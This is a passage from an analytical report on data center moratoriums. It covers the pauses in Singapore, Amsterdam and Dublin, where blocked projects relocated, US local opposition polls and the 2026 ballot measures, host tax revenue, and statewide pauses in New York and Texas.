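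Many of Johor's data centers would not have fit in Singapore anyway. Most offer more than 100 MW, according to a Knight Frank report cited by BeBeez, which is more than all the capacity Singapore awarded in 2023. Singapore was also the second most expensive place in the world to build a data center in 2025, at $14.53 per watt, according to JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call*. At that price, 100 MW would cost about $1.45 billion.

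When Singapore stopped accepting projects, developers also looked to the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. By mid-2025, however, they planned only 170 MW there, compared with 2,570 MW in Johor, according to JLL figures in w.media's *Johor & Kuala Lumpur to emerge as Southeast Asia’s biggest data center* (2025). The pause cannot explain this fifteenfold difference, since both places are near Singapore. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) points to Johor's abundant land, cheaper power and overland cable links to Singapore.

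Suppose Singapore would have added 150 MW a year without the pause, two and a half times its later quota. That comes to 600 MW over the four years before the 2023 awards. If all of it went to Johor, it would make up about two-thirds of the capacity operating there in 2026 but less than a tenth of the planned 7,000 MW. On these assumptions, the pause explains much of Johor's early growth, while cheap land and power and AI demand explain most of what developers want to build next. The pause may still have had a large indirect effect, because it gave the first big developers a reason to try Johor.

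### Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer

Of the three moratoriums, the Dutch one is the most similar to a US moratorium. On July 11, 2019, the council of Haarlemmermeer, the municipality next to Amsterdam that includes Schiphol airport, adopted a "preparatory decision", which under Dutch law gives notice of a new zoning plan and can freeze development until the plan is in place. Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019) put data centers "on hold" throughout the municipality for one year. Amsterdam did the same. Projects already under way could continue, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019).

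The councils wanted more control over where data centers went. Existing zoning allowed data centers at many sites, and grid companies had to supply them with power by law, the trade publication Computable reported. Officials could not refuse a permit for a data center in a business zone if the plans met the building rules, Stibbe's *Increasing control of data centre locations* explains. Data centers were using about 18% of Haarlemmermeer's electricity, and parts of the local grid were short of capacity (Gemeente Haarlemmermeer, 2020).

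The pause ended after a year, and both municipalities adopted policies to guide growth for the next ten years. Amsterdam then became stricter. According to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Kennisgeving Voorbereidingsbesluit datacenters* (2023), its council adopted a second preparatory decision in November 2023 so that it could write a "no, unless" policy into its zoning. The national government also restricted new hyperscale data centers, defined as those with more than 10 hectares and a 70 MW connection. Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch data center market* names Eemshaven, in the far north, and Hollands Kroon, north of Amsterdam, in connection with the rule. The rule exempts hyperscale data centers that already existed or had permission.

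Haarlemmermeer had hoped that some projects would relocate. In its 2020 policy, it considered how much of the region's demand to accommodate and which data centers could go elsewhere in the region or the country. But Buck Consultants International and CE Delft (2020) found that electricity for additional data centers was very limited across the Amsterdam region, except in the polder area, which is reclaimed land.

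It is hard to tell how many projects moved. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Amsterdam pauses data center building*, the industry association counted 771 MW in the Amsterdam market in 2019, up nearly 20% in a year, and claimed it was Europe's largest hub. That total included Agriport, a site in Hollands Kroon, outside the two municipalities. A later total for the same area would therefore not change if a project moved from Amsterdam to Agriport.

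Amsterdam has lost ground to other cities since then. Almost five years after the pause began, it was third in Europe and about to fall behind Paris, according to Data Center Dynamics' *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium*. In July 2026, The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* put London at 39% of the capacity in five major European markets, Frankfurt and Paris at 18% each, and Dublin at 15%. That leaves about 10% for the fifth, presumably Amsterdam.

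These rankings depend heavily on which data centers analysts include. KPMG's *Ireland's data centre policy reset* puts Dublin at 1,150 MW in the first half of 2025, almost level with London's 1,189 MW, whereas the newspaper's figures give London more than twice Dublin's share. Amsterdam could also have kept growing while Paris grew faster. The rankings are therefore only weak evidence that the pause drove away investment.

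### Dublin's grid connections

Dublin's moratorium applied to new electricity connections. In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to consider whether a proposed data center was in a part of the network with spare capacity, could cut its demand when asked and could generate its own power. EirGrid, the state-owned national grid operator, decided that Dublin had no spare capacity. Shortly before Christmas it began telling developers that it would not connect new data centers in the area until at least 2028, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*.

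EirGrid was considering just under 30 applications when the new criteria came out. The Irish Times' *EirGrid halts talks with potential data centres over electricity curbs* reported that EirGrid soon closed, or began closing, most of them. Data centers that already had connection agreements could proceed, including ones still under construction, but permission to build was not enough on its own. Planners also cited the shortage in refusing new buildings, including an expansion of Google's campus in South Dublin, according to The Journal (2024).

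Some developers tried to get gas for on-site generators. By November 2023, 11 data centers had contracts for up to 2,100 MW of gas, and another 19 had made formal enquiries, according to figures given to the Oireachtas (2023), Ireland's parliament. But the state gas company had stopped signing new contracts after a government policy statement in July 2022. The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025) reported that some applicants had waited up to three years. The data center company Equinix had a gas contract but could not build the connection because its application for grid power had been "terminated".

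In 2022 Microsoft and Amazon reportedly put a €2 billion Irish expansion on hold, according to Engadget's *Microsoft and Amazon reportedly halt plans to build data centers in Ireland*. TechRadar's *Microsoft and Amazon have had to cancel several new data centers* said Microsoft was considering Britain, Spain and Germany instead. Two years later an industry group that was lobbying the government to remove the curbs said they were pushing big projects to other European countries. None of these reports links a refused Dublin application to a particular building elsewhere.

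The limit took years to affect electricity use. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, data centers' consumption rose 91%, from 4,012 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2021 to 7,663 GWh in 2025. Annual growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2025. The connection limit probably contributed to the slowdown, but KPMG expects much of the growth to 2034 to come from existing agreements that data centers have not fully used. A developer with a large connection can keep filling its buildings for years after the grid operator stops accepting new connections.

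The blanket refusal ended in December 2025, more than two years early, when the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the regulator, published a new policy. It requires new data centers to provide generation or storage matching their maximum demand, on site or nearby. Within six years of starting up, they must also match at least 80% of their annual electricity use with renewable electricity from new Irish projects. Grid operators now assess each location separately instead of treating the whole Dublin region alike.

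McCann FitzGerald's *Storm in a DCCOPP* explains that large data centers cannot operate until their matching generation is ready. The policy therefore lets developers back in if they can solve the power shortage themselves. It may not last in its current form, because in November 2026 the High Court began hearing a challenge by three environmental groups who object to data centers relying on fossil fuels, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026).

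### Why relocation was easier from Singapore

| | Singapore | Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019 to July 2022 | July 2019 to mid-2020 | Late 2021 to December 2025 |
| Who acted | National government | Two municipal councils | Energy regulator and grid operator |
| What stopped | New data centers | New data centers | New grid connections |
| What continued | Some existing projects and expansions | Projects under way | Projects with connection agreements |
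| What followed | Competitions for 80 MW, then 200 MW | Location policies, later "no, unless" | Connections for developers that provide matching power |
| Nearest alternative | Johor, with land and power | Other parts of the region, most short of power | Other parts of Ireland |

Johor wanted the projects, and Malaysian agencies helped foreign operators enter the market. Amsterdam's neighbor imposed its own moratorium at the same time as the city. Other parts of Ireland might have hosted projects turned away from Dublin, but 65 of the country's 70 data centers were around the capital when EirGrid stopped new connections. RTÉ reported that the distance between linked facilities can slow data transfers enough to matter to large companies. A site across the country was therefore a poor substitute for some of these companies.

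Johor was close enough to avoid much of this problem, although Singapore kept the workloads that need the fastest response, according to w.media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI*. Power was just as important. Developers leaving Singapore could get cheaper electricity nearby, while those leaving Dublin had to connect to a different part of the grid.

The length of a pause affects whether moving is worthwhile. A developer that owned land in Amsterdam could wait a year for the new rules. In Dublin, EirGrid's original date of 2028 meant a wait of about six years, which gave developers a much stronger reason to look elsewhere. In Singapore, waiting had limited value because only small amounts of capacity became available even after the pause ended.

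### What carries over to US towns

A developer that loses a site in a US town may find it easier to relocate than one leaving Singapore. The next jurisdiction may be minutes away, under the same state law and served by the same utility. If that jurisdiction accepts data centers and the power lines can serve both sites, much of the blocked construction could move there even during a short moratorium. Dublin shows why grid capacity matters. If a substation or transmission line is full, moving to another town it serves does not help.

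Neighboring local governments can also impose moratoriums at the same time, as Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer did and as clusters of US towns have done. But a developer that only needs to keep its power connection can often look for sites in several towns or counties, and network distance matters less for AI training than it did for Dublin's linked facilities.

A US county next to one with a moratorium is less likely to see a boom like Johor's. Land and power were much cheaper in Johor than in Singapore, so Johor attracted projects that Singapore would never have hosted. Adjoining counties usually have more similar costs, so a county that allows data centers may gain the project its neighbor refused without becoming a major hub.

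Like the earlier moratoriums, most US ones exempt projects that are already approved. In Ireland, such projects helped keep electricity use rising for at least four years. Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin did not simply return to their old rules, and US cities such as Tulsa are also writing new ones.

Johor has also vetted data center projects more strictly since 2024, and late in 2025 it banned two types of data center that use very large amounts of water. A data center complex in southern Johor has since drawn the first protests of their kind in Malaysia. Nicholas Tuan, an analyst at the property firm Savills, told Reuters that investment might start moving to other countries in the region, and that developers were already making more inquiries about Thailand.

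## Whether enough willing hosts remain

Johor wanted the data centers that Singapore turned away. A US developer that loses a site also needs a willing host. In polls from the second half of 2026, between half and three-quarters of Americans opposed a data center near their homes, and on November 3 voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But developers need only perhaps a few dozen places with land, power and officials who will approve the project, and the tax revenue is large enough that some officials still want data centers.

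### What a data center pays its host

A data center pays its host mainly through property tax. The county or city taxes the land and buildings, and some states also let it tax the computers, which usually cost more than everything else on the site. Local governments may also collect permit fees, taxes on electricity use, and payments the developer agreed to make in return for approval.

Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, taxed computer equipment at a much higher rate than real estate in 2025. The rates were $4.15 and about 80 cents per $100 of assessed value. The county assesses a computer at 50% of its purchase price in the first year and lowers that by ten percentage points a year until it reaches 10%.

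By Epoch AI's cost figures, the computers for a 100 MW data center cost about $3 billion and everything else costs about $1.4 billion. Loudoun County's tax on the computers would be about $62 million in the first year, $50 million in the second and $12 million in the fifth. Tax on the land and buildings would add about $11 million a year if the county assessed them at cost. Total revenue would therefore fall by about two-thirds in four years unless the owner bought new computers, which AI companies often do.

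Loudoun County expected close to $900 million in taxes from data centers in its 2025 fiscal year, or about $2,000 for each of its roughly 440,000 residents. Few other places could collect that much, even with as many data centers. Ohio, for example, no longer taxes most business equipment. A 100 MW data center that would pay about $74 million in its first year in Loudoun would pay $11 million if the county kept its real estate rate but didn't tax computers.

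Many localities also try to attract projects with abatements, which waive part or all of the tax for a set number of years. Computers lose value so quickly that the early years bring in the most tax. In the Loudoun example, a full three-year abatement on the computers would cost the county 80% of the equipment tax it would otherwise collect over five years.

A tax increment financing district sets aside the extra property tax from a new development to pay for roads, pipes and other infrastructure that serves it, so little of the money may reach the general budget for years. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed requiring a public vote on any such district above $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

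Data centers create few permanent jobs for their cost. Construction can employ hundreds of people, but a finished building may need only a few dozen. Yet when Gallup asked supporters of data centers for their reasons, 55% mentioned jobs and only 13% mentioned tax revenue. Goreham's argument that revenue wins towns over depends on a benefit that few residents have in mind, though the officials who write the budget do.

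### The Oregon towns that want them

On October 20, 2026, the city council of Umatilla, Oregon, declared an emergency because it feared losing data centers. Governor Tina Kotek had told the state's environmental agency to pause certain air and water permits for new or expanded data centers until July 2027. The council cited a "threat of widespread financial loss", according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026). Officials elsewhere in eastern and central Oregon, where developers have built many of the state's largest data centers, also worried about revenue.

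Of Umatilla's four projects, one was about two-thirds of the way through permitting, another was halfway, and two were under contract. The city expected developers to pay for about $12 million of water infrastructure and to help cover a voter-approved bond for a police station, which would have lowered homeowners' property taxes. Megaw (2026), in *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief*, notes that the city did not face an immediate budget shortfall. It stood to lose money it had planned on but not yet received.

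The losses could also turn out smaller than the council feared. The city manager said the environmental agency would keep processing applications until they reached the public-comment stage, so a project not due to reach that stage before July 2027 might lose little time. But Umatilla warned that the effects could last two years or longer.

Umatilla is still good evidence for Goreham's view. Its council wants more data centers after years of living with them, and the county commissioners voted unanimously to seek legal advice on the governor's directive. Only three residents spoke at the council meeting, and one supported the declaration. Another, Mary Cahill, was concerned about how much the city was spending and wondered whether it had become too dependent on the industry.

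Other Oregon cities have gone the opposite way. Officials in Hillsboro, the state's main technology hub, supported the push to slow and regulate data centers. North Plains considered setting aside 100 acres for data centers to raise tax revenue, but dropped the idea after residents objected to a large expansion of the area open to development. Its council has since voted unanimously to start work on a permanent ban. North Plains is more worrying for developers than a town that never wanted a data center, because its officials knew about the revenue and still changed course.

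### What the polls asked

Gallup first asked about local data centers in March 2026. It polled 1,000 adults, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. It asked whether they favored or opposed building a data center in their area to support AI technology in the United States. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% were opposed and 27% in favor, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

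Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition between urban and rural residents, which may be its most important result for relocation. Opposition was higher in the South (75%) and the Midwest (76%) than in the East (68%) and the West (63%). Texas, Georgia, Ohio and Indiana, where developers plan many of their data centers, are all in the South or Midwest. A developer who leaves a suburb for the countryside, or Virginia for Ohio, should not expect residents to be friendlier on average.

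Other pollsters found similar majorities with somewhat different questions. Texas Scorecard reported that 65% of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac University polled in March opposed "the building of an AI data center in their community". The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* also found 65% opposed among 3,200 adults. In mid-August, Heatmap Pro polled 2,045 registered voters and found 75% opposed, according to TechRadar (2026).

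Poll results on local data centers depend heavily on the answers people can choose from. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports 49% opposed in February and March, when Gallup found 71%. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did so in its next survey. Gallup offered no middle answer, so some of the people it counted as opposed probably had no firm view.

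Comparing answers to the same question is a safer way to tell whether opposition is growing. Annenberg's figure had risen to 61% in a June and July survey of 1,320 adult citizens. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home in late October, up from 28% in January.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Where the data center would be | Opposed |
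|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | January | Within three miles of home | 28% |
| Annenberg | February–March | In your area, with a neutral answer | 49% |
| Gallup | March | In your area | 71% |
| Quinnipiac | March | In your community | 65% |
| Annenberg | June–July | In your area, with a neutral answer | 61% |
| Heatmap Pro | August | Near your community | 75% |
| Politico | Late October | Within three miles of home | 50% |

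Support for building data centers anywhere in the country has also fallen, from 65% of voters in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026 (Change Research, 2026). Moving the buildings to another county evidently would not satisfy some opponents.

*How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* reports a Pew Research Center survey of 8,512 adults in January. 23% said data centers were mostly good for local tax revenue and 12% said mostly bad. For the environment, 4% said mostly good and 39% mostly bad, and for home energy costs, 6% said mostly good and 38% mostly bad. More people were unsure about tax revenue than about any other item, so local officials who want a data center may still be able to persuade some residents that the money is worth having.

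Residents may care more about energy and water prices than about tax revenue. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports a June poll that asked 1,000 people what would be on their minds if a developer proposed a data center nearby. About 59% said higher energy or water prices, and 27% said more tax revenue.

None of these polls measures how many willing hosts there are. A national survey of 1,000 people averages over more than 3,000 counties, most of which no developer is considering. If one county in 50 would accept a data center, there would be about 60 willing counties, and at 1 GW each they could host roughly as much capacity as SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2028. A national poll could not rule that out, because it could only show that the average place is unwilling. That is a bigger problem for a developer who needs a particular site than for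 one who can search the whole country.

### The ballot measures of November 3

In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counts 41 local measures on data centers in the midterm elections for Ballotpedia, a reference site on US elections. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The remaining measure, in Harwood, North Dakota, was the only one on which voters did not side against data centers.

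| Measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Public vote on large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees for tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
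| Advisory question against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Rezoning that would allow data centers | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Defeated |
| Data centers as a permitted use | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada | Defeated |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Defeated |
| Advisory question for data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Extra review of large developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Defeated |

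Voters passed 17 full or partial bans, which developers cannot wait out, and only three moratoriums. The partial bans may matter almost as much to AI companies as the full ones. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 MW. A typical AI campus uses several times that much power.

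Nine of the 41 measures were advisory and not binding. The seven that asked voters to endorse data centers are still informative, because project supporters would have welcomed a yes and voters rejected all seven.

Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so the votes came disproportionately from places where opponents were already organized. In Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 measures, a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped local leaders draft the wording. A town whose residents don't mind data centers has little reason to hold a vote, so the 40-to-1 result exaggerates how rare such towns are. For the same reason, Mahoney's finding that 77% of voters rejected data center development does not measure national opinion.

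Counts of the measures differ slightly. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a Fortune count of 45, which Eastmoney's *美国地方公投几乎全部对数据中心扩张亮起红灯 北达科他Harwood小镇成唯一例外* (2026) attributes to the polling firm Redbud Consulting. Redbud's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) added measures from another tracker, county election offices and local news to Ballotpedia's list, so it probably includes a few that Ballotpedia missed or left out. Redbud counts a measure if the question itself is about data centers, which takes some judgment when the wording covers all large developments.

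Ballotpedia counted 41 measures in 10 states on November 3, while another count puts more than 40 measures in 13 states. The second count may include votes on other days. Voters decided six measures earlier in 2026, all in favor of limits, and three more were due in December. Two of those three were in Arkansas, which had none on November 3.

The number of measures also overstates the number of places that voted, because Wilmington alone had four separate rezoning questions. By any of these counts, the places that voted are a tiny share of US localities, and their votes removed far fewer possible sites than the hundreds of moratoriums did. The votes' larger effect may be on officials elsewhere who were thinking of approving a project.

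### Whether data centers decided any races

The best-known loser was Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, whom the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated. Abbott had turned against unrestricted building months before the election, so his defeat may not show that voters rejected the industry, even though Texas has more planned data center capacity than any other state. In June he urged lawmakers to regulate data centers aggressively (Grist, 2026), and Texas had paused permits for large ones by the time Annenberg published its summer survey.

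Democrats were also winning across the country for many reasons. Bonatesta reports that they gained a net 262 state legislative seats and took control of at least 11 chambers, including the Texas House. A swing that broad would have put Abbott at risk whatever he did about data centers. He may have lost some votes over the issue, but the published evidence doesn't show that he lost the election over it.

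The issue was more prominent in Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his Senate campaign and called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won. *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) describes Ohio as the epicenter of the movement, and a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. Brown's win is probably the strongest evidence that data centers mattered in a major race, though he also benefited from the national swing.

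Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) reports that Democrats who had campaigned on reining in data centers swept congressional and governor's races. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* says that opposition had a "huge impact" on the midterms. NBC's exit poll gives both claims some support, since 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*).

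However, the exit poll combined AI with data centers, and a voter can worry about AI and jobs without caring where data centers are built. An issue can also be important to voters without changing their votes. A Democrat who would have voted for Brown anyway could still have called the issue important.

In many races, the candidates took similar positions on data centers. Both major candidates for governor of Oregon supported a moratorium. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro and his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, each ran ads attacking the other's past support for data centers. In a July poll of the state's voters, 56% approved of Shapiro overall, but only 24% approved of how he was handling data centers. He then announced what he called the strictest guardrails in the nation. An issue is unlikely to decide a race when both candidates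 take the same side, but it can still change what the winner does in office.

Researchers could test the effect by comparing the vote swing in counties with a contested data center to that in similar counties without one. Until someone does, the evidence is better for local offices, where voters have removed officials specifically over a data center, as in Warrenton and Cascade Locks. Developers also need approval from these local officials first.

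### Signs that opposition could ease

A week before the election, Bolt's *Is America Getting Over Its Data Center Panic?* (2026) argued in the conservative outlet Townhall that opposition was easing and support was growing. The other polls from that period don't support this. Opposition in Politico's late-October poll was the highest since Politico began asking in January. A CNBC poll that month found 63% against a nearby AI data center and 13% in favor, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

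Rasmussen published a figure of 57% opposed on November 23, lower than Heatmap Pro's 75% in August. But the two pollsters asked different questions of different samples, so the gap doesn't establish a trend. Opposition may have leveled off by late autumn. To show a decline, a pollster would have to repeat its own question and get a clearly lower number.

Some Republicans are the most likely to become willing hosts. Trump has argued that communities blocking data centers are choosing poverty over buildings that bring in a great deal of money. In the CNBC poll, more of his MAGA supporters would oppose a data center within 10 miles of home (40%) than would back one (29%), but opposition was much higher among Democrats, at 80%. If Trump persuades more of his voters, the willing hosts will increasingly be in strongly Republican counties, which are often rural and have land.

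Harwood was the only place where voters sided with the industry on November 3. They rejected, 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large development. The result is weaker evidence of a willing host than the headlines suggest, because residents were not voting on whether to have a data center at all.

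The council had already rezoned 320 acres for Applied Digital's multibillion-dollar project in September 2025, and the measure would not have affected the project, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*.

Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, said it also covered other businesses and would have been a financial burden on a small city. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reported that the measure's supporters attributed the loss in large part to an organized campaign by its opponents. The vote suggests that a town with a data center on the way can choose not to make the next one harder to build, but it doesn't show that Harwood would welcome a second.

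Developers can also offer more. Global Strategy Group's *NEW POLL RESULTS* (2026) calls voters' views "deeply fluid" and finds them receptive to local data centers that run on wind and solar power. The firm's client was Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, so the finding supports the client's cause. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) suggests that many Americans care more about how a data center would affect life in their community than about their power bills. If so, money alone may not be enough, and a developer might do better to offer a quieter building farther from homes.

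Such offers have had mixed results. Umatilla's council wants the water works and tax relief that developers would pay for. But concessions did not save Project Jarvis in Florida, and promised revenue did not win over Matthews. Developers could afford to offer more. In the Loudoun example, five years of property tax come to about $240 million, or 5.5% of what the data center cost to build and equip. A developer that now asks for an abatement could pay the full tax instead, and as willing hosts become scarcer, those that remain can demand full payment.

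### Whether opposition follows the projects

If residents object to data centers only when they hear about one nearby, a project will create new opponents wherever it goes. Annenberg's results point that way, since people seem to object to the data centers themselves rather than to AI. Between spring and summer, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 percentage points while views of AI in general hardly changed. People who used AI heavily were about as opposed as people who never used it (60% and 64%).

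Familiarity with data centers doesn't appear to make people view them more favorably either. Among people who had heard a lot about data centers, 67% thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative*. This may be partly because people who already dislike data centers read more about them. Still, proposing a data center in a county where residents haven't thought about the subject may prompt them to do so.

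Individual projects have met both opposition and support. Provident met opposition at both of its Indiana sites, while Tract found a supportive mayor near its first Arizona site. Ohio has more than 200 data centers in operation, but places that already have them are not consistently more welcoming to new ones. Umatilla wants more, while Hillsboro wants fewer.

A single large rural county would have enough land for all the recently cancelled data centers, but not enough power. Project Sail would put 900 MW on 831 acres. At that density, the 8.2 GW or more that Heatmap counted as cancelled between January 2025 and March 2026 would fit on about 12 square miles, a small part of such a county. But 8.2 GW is about ten times what San Diego draws on average, and no county has that much to spare. Developers would have to spread the projects over many counties or wait years for new power plants and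 transmission lines.

There are probably enough willing places to take most of the capacity blocked so far, though not quickly, and not always where power is available. The number of willing places will shrink if more towns follow North Plains. Relying on a few large hosts also makes the industry more vulnerable to a single decision. Umatilla's council, its county commissioners and its developers all wanted to go ahead, but one directive from the governor put four projects in doubt.

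## Statewide pauses and ways local bans are overridden

A state's approvals apply everywhere inside its borders, including in places that want data centers, so Oregon's governor could put Umatilla's projects in doubt. New York, Texas and Oregon paused some of their approvals between July and October 2026. The Texas pause alone put almost 50 GW of projects at risk of delay, more than twice the 21 GW in areas with local moratoriums. But none of the three pauses stopped all construction, and there is no public record of a developer leaving one of these states because of them. The states' restrictions had the greater effect by late 2026, although developers had defeated some local bans in court and the Trump administration had sided with the industry.

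### Why the size of the area matters

A developer who needs a site within 50 miles of Syracuse, New York, has about 7,850 square miles to search. A moratorium in a county 25 miles long and 25 miles wide would close 8% of that area, while a complete statewide moratorium would close all of it.

A developer who leaves one town for another in the same state can often keep the same utility and will still pay the same state taxes. Leaving New York or Texas usually means changing utilities and state tax systems, and losing a place in the queue for power. The New York Independent System Operator runs the grid only in New York, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main Texas grid, operates only in Texas. A developer who moves to another state may therefore wait years for a new connection.

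A state can also block data centers in towns that would accept them. If North Plains, Oregon, refuses a data center, Umatilla might accept it, but the developer can't build it there if the state has stopped issuing permits that the project needs in either place.

Governors ordered all three pauses, which limits their reach. A governor's order generally binds state agencies but does not affect local zoning and building permits. A legislature can suspend local approvals too, but no state had enacted a law doing so by the time New York acted in July.

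### New York

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026. It applies to data centers that use, or could use, 50 MW or more. The state's environmental department must stop processing certain discretionary permits for these data centers, including some air, water and wetland permits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

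Local governments can still rezone land and issue building permits, so a large data center may be able to go ahead if it needs no discretionary state permit or if its state application was already complete on July 14. But the Associated Press reported that New York had "blocked the construction" of new large data centers (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*).

The length of the pause is also unclear. Hochul's press release described a moratorium of up to one year, but the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) pointed out that the order has no such limit. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes studying data centers' environmental effects, and the order sets no deadline for that study. The department must hold a technical conference by December 31, 2026, and publish proposals on connecting large power users by February 12, 2027, but neither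 step ends the pause.

New York had nearly 12 GW of data center requests in its grid queue in May, more than 8 GW of which had arrived in 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. The real estate publication Bisnow, in *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026), estimated that the moratorium affected $10 billion of development. At Epoch AI's rate of $14 billion per gigawatt for everything except the computers, that would pay for about 0.7 GW. Most of the queue was probably at an early stage or speculative.

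Some of the real projects were already delayed for other reasons. In Tonawanda, near Buffalo, a developer wants to build a $2 billion, 300 MW data center on the site of a former coke plant. By early June, the application was on hold because of a backlog at the grid operator, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026). If that backlog outlasts the state's pause, the pause will not delay the project further. The institute also describes proposals of 635 MW near Massena, 300 MW in Lysander, 200 MW in Ilion and 180 MW in Albany, all of which exceed the state's threshold.

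Local review continues alongside the order. DataBank's lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal that the company's 15 MW expansion in Orangetown is exempt because even the enlarged data center would use less than 50 MW. The town's planning board then voted unanimously to require a deeper environmental review of the expansion.

The legislature had passed a stricter measure on June 4. Its one-year moratorium would apply above 20 MW, and the Rockefeller Institute describes it as covering siting, construction and the start of operations. An earlier version would have lasted three years. The bill orders a study due no sooner than 18 months after enactment, so the moratorium could end before the state has the results. In July, Hochul issued her own order instead of signing the bill. According to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*,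 on December 2 Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, spoke at a rally for stricter rules, and legislation was on its way to the governor's desk.

### Texas

A statewide pause could affect far more planned data center capacity in Texas than in Virginia. Texas has 129 operating data centers with 7,036 MW and another 241 planned with 98,633 MW, according to Cleanview data cited in Commercial Observer's *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*. Virginia has more than twice as much capacity in operation (17,378 MW) but only 36,406 MW planned.

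On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and the grid operator ERCOT to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any of them moved forward. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) reports that connection requests to ERCOT totaled more than 474 GW, over five times the grid's record peak demand. About 90% were for data centers. Developers must disclose their tax breaks, power and water use, owners, and measures against noise and other nuisances. The state will deny a connection to any project that does not meet its requirements.

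ERCOT responded by pausing Batch Zero, its first joint study of about 300 large projects. Inside Climate News, in *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*, describes what a developer must do to stay in the batch:

- Prove control of the site, for example with a lease or purchase agreement.
- Show orders or delivery schedules for equipment that takes months or years to arrive.
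- Post $50,000 per megawatt, which comes to $25 million for a 500 MW data center.

ERCOT staff also planned to visit projects due to connect soon. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that these checks generally apply to projects of 75 MW or more, while a separate survey of effects on communities applies to those of 25 MW or more. ERCOT aimed to file its reports by December 10 and did not expect the first projects to move forward until mid-December.

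This pause applies to new grid connections. Projects that are under construction and already have ERCOT's approval can continue (Weber, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*, 2026). Developers can also generate power on site (Seyfarth, *Texas Pauses Pending Data Center Grid Interconnections for Project-by-Project Audit*, 2026), though this usually means burning gas, which can draw objections from neighbors. They can also build in a part of Texas that ERCOT does not serve, such as El Paso, where Meta is building a data center (The Next Web, *Texas called itself the “epicenter of AI*).

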